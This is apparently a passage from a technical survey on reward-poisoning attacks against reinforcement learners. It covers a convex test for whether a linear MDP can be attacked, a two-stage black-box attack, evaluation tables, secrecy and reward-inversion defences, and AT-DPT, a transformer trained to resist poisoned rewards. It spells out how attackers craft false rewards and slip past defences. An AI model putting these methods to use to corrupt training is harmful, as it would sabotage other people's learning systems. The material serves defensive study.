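Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues developed a general test of whether a linear MDP can be attacked. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. They call an environment *attackable* for a given target policy if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. Otherwise the environment is *intrinsically robust* to that target.

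The test looks for false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$, one set for each step $h$ of an episode, that give the target policy the largest possible lead, $\epsilon$. It maximises $\epsilon$ subject to three conditions:

$$Q_h^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_h^\dagger(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h$$

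$$\|\theta_h^\dagger\| \le \sqrt d$$

The first condition makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$ under the false rewards. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker alters no rewards while the learner takes that action. Both apply in every state the target policy visits. The third limits the size of the false weights. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently when the number of states and actions is finite. The environment is attackable if the largest feasible $\epsilon$ is positive and robust if it is zero or negative.

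Shared features can make an environment robust even when there is only one state. Suppose a music service describes three songs by the features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Whatever the weights, the third song's predicted reward is halfway between those of the other two, so it can never beat both. An attacker who wants to promote the third song would have to keep tampering for ever. A learner that estimated each song's reward separately would not have this protection, because the attacker could lower the first two estimates without affecting the third. Robustness therefore depends on how the learner represents the environment as well as on the environment.

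Whether the attack succeeds also depends on which rewards the system accepts. The reported optimum for Rangi and colleagues' example is −0.1, which matches the shortfall calculated above, but this assumes that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. If only the weights were limited, the attacker could report −1 for each move and succeed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that their proof also works with a direct limit on the change to each reward, like the one in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*.

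### Why the sign decides

If the optimum is positive, the solution to the problem gives the false rewards that the attacker reports whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The learner appears to lose at least $\epsilon$ with each departure, so the attack's total cost grows no faster than the learner's regret, as with the full-knowledge penalties.

The proof in the other direction supposes that an attack succeeds with little total tampering even though the optimum is negative. The learner is LSVI-UCB, which fits a linear estimate of Q to all its past data and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Since the attack succeeds, the learner takes the target actions in nearly every episode and collects a lot of data on them. Since there is little total tampering, the average per record shrinks towards zero, and the learner's estimates for the target actions approach the true values. The learner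 keeps choosing those actions, so its estimates for the alternatives must be no higher. The estimates therefore describe false rewards that leave the target actions unchanged and make them at least as good as the alternatives. That would be a solution with $\epsilon \ge 0$, which contradicts the assumption that the optimum is negative. This argument also covers attacks that change over time, but the argument for an optimum of exactly zero covers only attacks of the form the test considers.

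"Intrinsically robust" therefore guarantees only that one ordinary no-regret learner resists every attack with little total corruption, and other learners might not. The main text calls this learner "vanilla LSVI-UCB", but the appendix uses a version in which the term pulling estimates towards zero grows stronger during training. The regret bound for this version grows with $T^{3/4}$, faster than the usual $\sqrt{T}$.

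Robustness to one target policy doesn't imply robustness to others, so a defender would have to run the test for every harmful policy of concern. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to an attacker who will accept any of several similar policies, provided they all visit the same states.

### The price of not knowing the environment

An attacker who doesn't know the rewards and transitions cannot run this test. The two-stage black-box attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replaces it with two simpler problems.

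In the first stage, the attacker uses only the features to find weights $q_h$ that rate the target action above every alternative. Reporting $\phi(s,a)^\top q_h$ as the reward would not give the learner these ratings, because the learner also counts the value of the next state. The attacker therefore estimates that extra value from the transitions it observes, as $\phi(s,a)^\top \hat b_h$, and subtracts it:

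$$\tilde r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\left(q_h - \hat b_h\right)$$

Once the estimate is accurate enough, the attacker stops adjusting these rewards and the learner settles on the target policy. The attacker can still read the genuine rewards before replacing them, so it finds out the target policy's true reward.

In the second stage, the attacker uses these earnings to calculate an upper limit on how much better each alternative could be. It then looks for penalties that exceed those limits but leave the target actions unchanged. The learner's records still contain the first stage's false rewards for target actions, so the attacker also makes temporary corrections to offset them.

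The theorem also requires data varied enough for accurate estimates, and the target's lead in each stage must be on the order of $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. It further assumes a limit on the learner's regret after the switch between stages, which is a substantial assumption because the learner's past data come from different rewards. If either problem has no solution, the algorithm classes the environment as "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that another attack might still work.

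With a first stage of about $\sqrt T$ episodes, the total cost is at most on the order of

$$d^{3/2}\,H^{5/2}\,S\,T^{3/4}$$

before constants and logarithms. For $d = 5$ features, episodes of $H = 10$ steps and $T = 20{,}000$ episodes, the formula gives $11.2 \times 316 \times 1{,}682 \approx 5.9$ million, without the factor $S$. But there are only 200,000 rewards in such a run, and the attacker can change each by at most 1. The bound is thus about 30 times the largest cost that is possible at all.

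It drops below that maximum only when $T$ exceeds $d^6H^6S^4$. This threshold is 15.6 billion episodes if we ignore $S$, and 2.5 quadrillion with 20 states. The theorem shows that the average cost per episode eventually goes to zero, but it provides no useful information about a training run of realistic length.

### How well the test predicted attacks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried their test on a small frozen-lake grid and three continuous control tasks. Because these tasks are not linear, the researchers used a neural network to learn features in which each task is approximately linear. The learned features vary between training runs, so the test can class the same task as vulnerable with one set of features and robust with another. For every task, the researchers collected 100 feature sets classed as vulnerable and 100 classed as robust, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

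The experiments tested whether the total change to the rewards stayed below a straight line fitted to the early part of the attack, and whether the agent showed the target behaviour, such as running backwards. The table gives the share of cases in which the result matched the prediction.

| Task | Vulnerable: cost slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: cost didn't slow | Robust: target behaviour didn't appear |
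|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

On the three control tasks, the white-box attack succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the cases classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 95 per cent of those classed as robust. Because this attack uses knowledge of the environment, these figures don't show how often an attacker without that knowledge would succeed.

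The failures are also weaker evidence than the successes. The attack and the test come from the same optimisation problem, so the attack is likely to fail when that problem has no good solution. Another attack might do better. Some of the measures of success are loose. On FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful if the agent didn't reach its original goal, whatever it did instead.

The paper's graphs compare the learner's policy with the target by the distance between their network weights. If the weights become nearly identical, so do the policies. But a large distance does not prove that the policies differ, because two networks with very different weights can choose the same actions. The table avoids this problem by measuring behaviour.

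A further test, on artificial environments with 20 states, examined how noise affects the predictions. When the optimum was more than 0.1 from zero, adding noise to the reward weights almost never changed the result. When it was closer to zero, agreement fell from 94 per cent with a little noise to 60 per cent with the most. Noise in the transition probabilities changed nothing, but even a little noise in the features often reversed the prediction. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a neural network has to learn the features.

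### What secrecy protects

A defender can hinder attacks that predict individual updates, such as VA2C-P, by keeping the learning algorithm secret. Secrecy does little against U2, fixed penalties or the attacks by Rangi and colleagues, which need only a learner that eventually finds good policies. Operators can't remove that property, because finding good policies is the purpose of training.

Hiding the genuine rewards from the attacker would stop more attacks. Both U2 and the reward-only attack by Rangi and colleagues estimate average rewards from the data, and the second stage of the attack above requires the genuine reward the target policy receives. But an attacker who replaces rewards with 0, or subtracts a penalty chosen in advance, doesn't need to see the genuine rewards.

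Hiding states and actions would be more effective, because the attacker could no longer tell when the agent had not taken the action the attacker wanted. The attacker could still corrupt rewards at random, but this did little damage in Yinglun Xu and colleagues' experiments. The protection may be incomplete, since *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2021) describes attacks on one-state learners.

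Encrypting the link between the environment and the learner would hide the data sent over it, and authenticating each message would expose any alteration. These measures would stop an interceptor, but not an annotator, who has to see the responses to compare them, or a vendor who writes the reward code.

### Working backwards from false rewards

Some defences assume that the attack has already happened. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an agent that knows the transition probabilities but receives a poisoned reward for every state and action. The attacker has full knowledge and makes the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean norm, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$.

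The defence relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker lowers an alternative policy's score only as far as necessary, so any alternative it had to lower ends up exactly $\epsilon$ behind the target. The agent can identify the target, which is the best policy under the poisoned rewards, and look for neighbouring policies that score exactly $\epsilon$ below it.

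Let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the true rewards $R$ and the poisoned rewards $\hat R$ must satisfy

$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi^\dagger}\right), \qquad \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0$$

where the sum covers only the neighbours exactly $\epsilon$ behind. The agent knows the directions in which the attacker could have moved the rewards, but not the distances $\alpha_{s,a}$.

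The two-state example from earlier sections shows how this works. The only genuine reward is 1 for staying in state 2, and the attacker wants the agent to stay in state 1 and leave state 2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the smallest change produces these rewards:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.367 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.267 | 0.367 |

The target policy now scores 0.367. The neighbouring policy that always stays scores 0.317. This is exactly 0.05 less, the gap the attacker needed, so the attacker may have lowered its score. The neighbour that always moves scores 0.183. This gap is larger than the attacker needed, so the agent can rule out a change aimed at that policy.

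The always-stay policy spends half its time staying in state 2 and half staying in state 1. The target spends three quarters of its time staying in state 1 and one quarter moving from state 2. A policy's true score is therefore its poisoned score plus an unknown $\alpha \ge 0$ times

$$0.5\,\psi(2,\text{stay}) - 0.25\,\psi(1,\text{stay}) - 0.25\,\psi(2,\text{move})$$

If this expression is negative, the true score could be far below the apparent one. The agent therefore considers only policies for which it is zero or positive, and picks the one with the best poisoned score. Solving this linear programme gives a policy that always stays in state 1 and stays in state 2 with probability 80 per cent. Its true score is 0.333, compared with 0 for the target policy and 0.75 for the best policy. The agent doesn't recover the best policy because it guards against the worst rewards consistent with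 what it sees.

In general, the defence guarantees that the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its poisoned score. On Banihashem and colleagues' four-state chain, the defended agent's true score was 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and a best possible score of 0.34. In some environments, however, the defended policy can be worse than the target policy in the worst case.

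The defence also relies on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the environment subtracts 5 from the reward for each non-target action. In the two-state example, the neighbouring policies then score 2 and 2.5 below the target policy. An agent looking for gaps of 0.05 would find none, conclude that the rewards were genuine and adopt the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues have a version for agents that know only an upper limit on the margin, but these gaps would exceed any modest limit. A defence designed for a fully informed attacker can miss a cruder one, although a simple check on the range of rewards might catch it.

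### Learners that tolerate false rewards

Corruption-robust algorithms assume nothing about the pattern of the false data, only a limit on its total amount, $C$. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, an algorithm by Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), whose regret over $T$ episodes is on the order of $\sqrt T + C^2$ when the attacker can see the learner's actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, corruption of 100 over a million episodes gives a regret of about 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. Corruption of 1,000 gives a regret of about a million, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

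The combined attack on actions and rewards needs a corruption total of about 1,000, the square root of a million, ignoring constant factors. BARBAR-RL therefore rules out attacks that use much less corruption, but its guarantee stops holding at roughly the level where a known attack begins to work. Rangi and colleagues use this to argue that no attack that works on every efficient learner can use substantially less corruption than theirs.

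*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026; first released in June 2025) describes a learner trained to handle false rewards. The learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it chooses each action in a new task by reading the history of actions and rewards. Its parameters stay fixed, so it learns about the task only from that history, and false rewards there can mislead it much as poisoning misleads an ordinary learner.

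The original Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns from many tasks to predict the best action. AT-DPT adds an adversarial training stage in which 200 attackers, one per task, learn to reduce its genuine reward while it learns to find the best action anyway. The attackers see each action and its genuine reward, and can corrupt each step with a fixed probability.

In the main test, the learner chose among five options for 500 steps, and the attacker could corrupt 40 per cent of those steps. Average rewards lay between 0 and 1, but the changes to the five options could have a combined size of 3, again measured as the square root of the sum of squares. The table shows the total regret, which would be about 167 if the learner chose at random.

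| Learner | Attack trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT did far better than the others against trained attackers, including those trained against other learners, but slightly worse against random changes. The two robust algorithms from earlier work barely improved on the ordinary versions, even after Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned or modified them. Robust Thompson sampling with its recommended settings did worse than the ordinary version.

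AT-DPT's advantage depended on having been trained against the kind of attacker it faced. The attackers in the table add a fixed amount to each option's reward. Against an adaptive attacker, which uses the history to choose each false reward, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88.1, about the same as for the ordinary algorithms. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret from 13.8 to 21.3 when there was no attack.

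The results were closer in tasks with more than one state. In a five-by-five grid with two goals, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 and natural policy gradient, an ordinary learning algorithm, earned 237 under the same attack. The difference is within the margin of error, although natural policy gradient first needed 100 episodes of practice in each grid. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and DPT earned 307, so robustness reduced the reward by about 13 per cent.

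AT-DPT also needs a source of correct actions during its own training and access to tasks with genuine rewards. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of the correct actions with the second-best option, the method's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. AT-DPT protects a learner against false rewards after deployment, but the developer must still keep attackers out of the original training.
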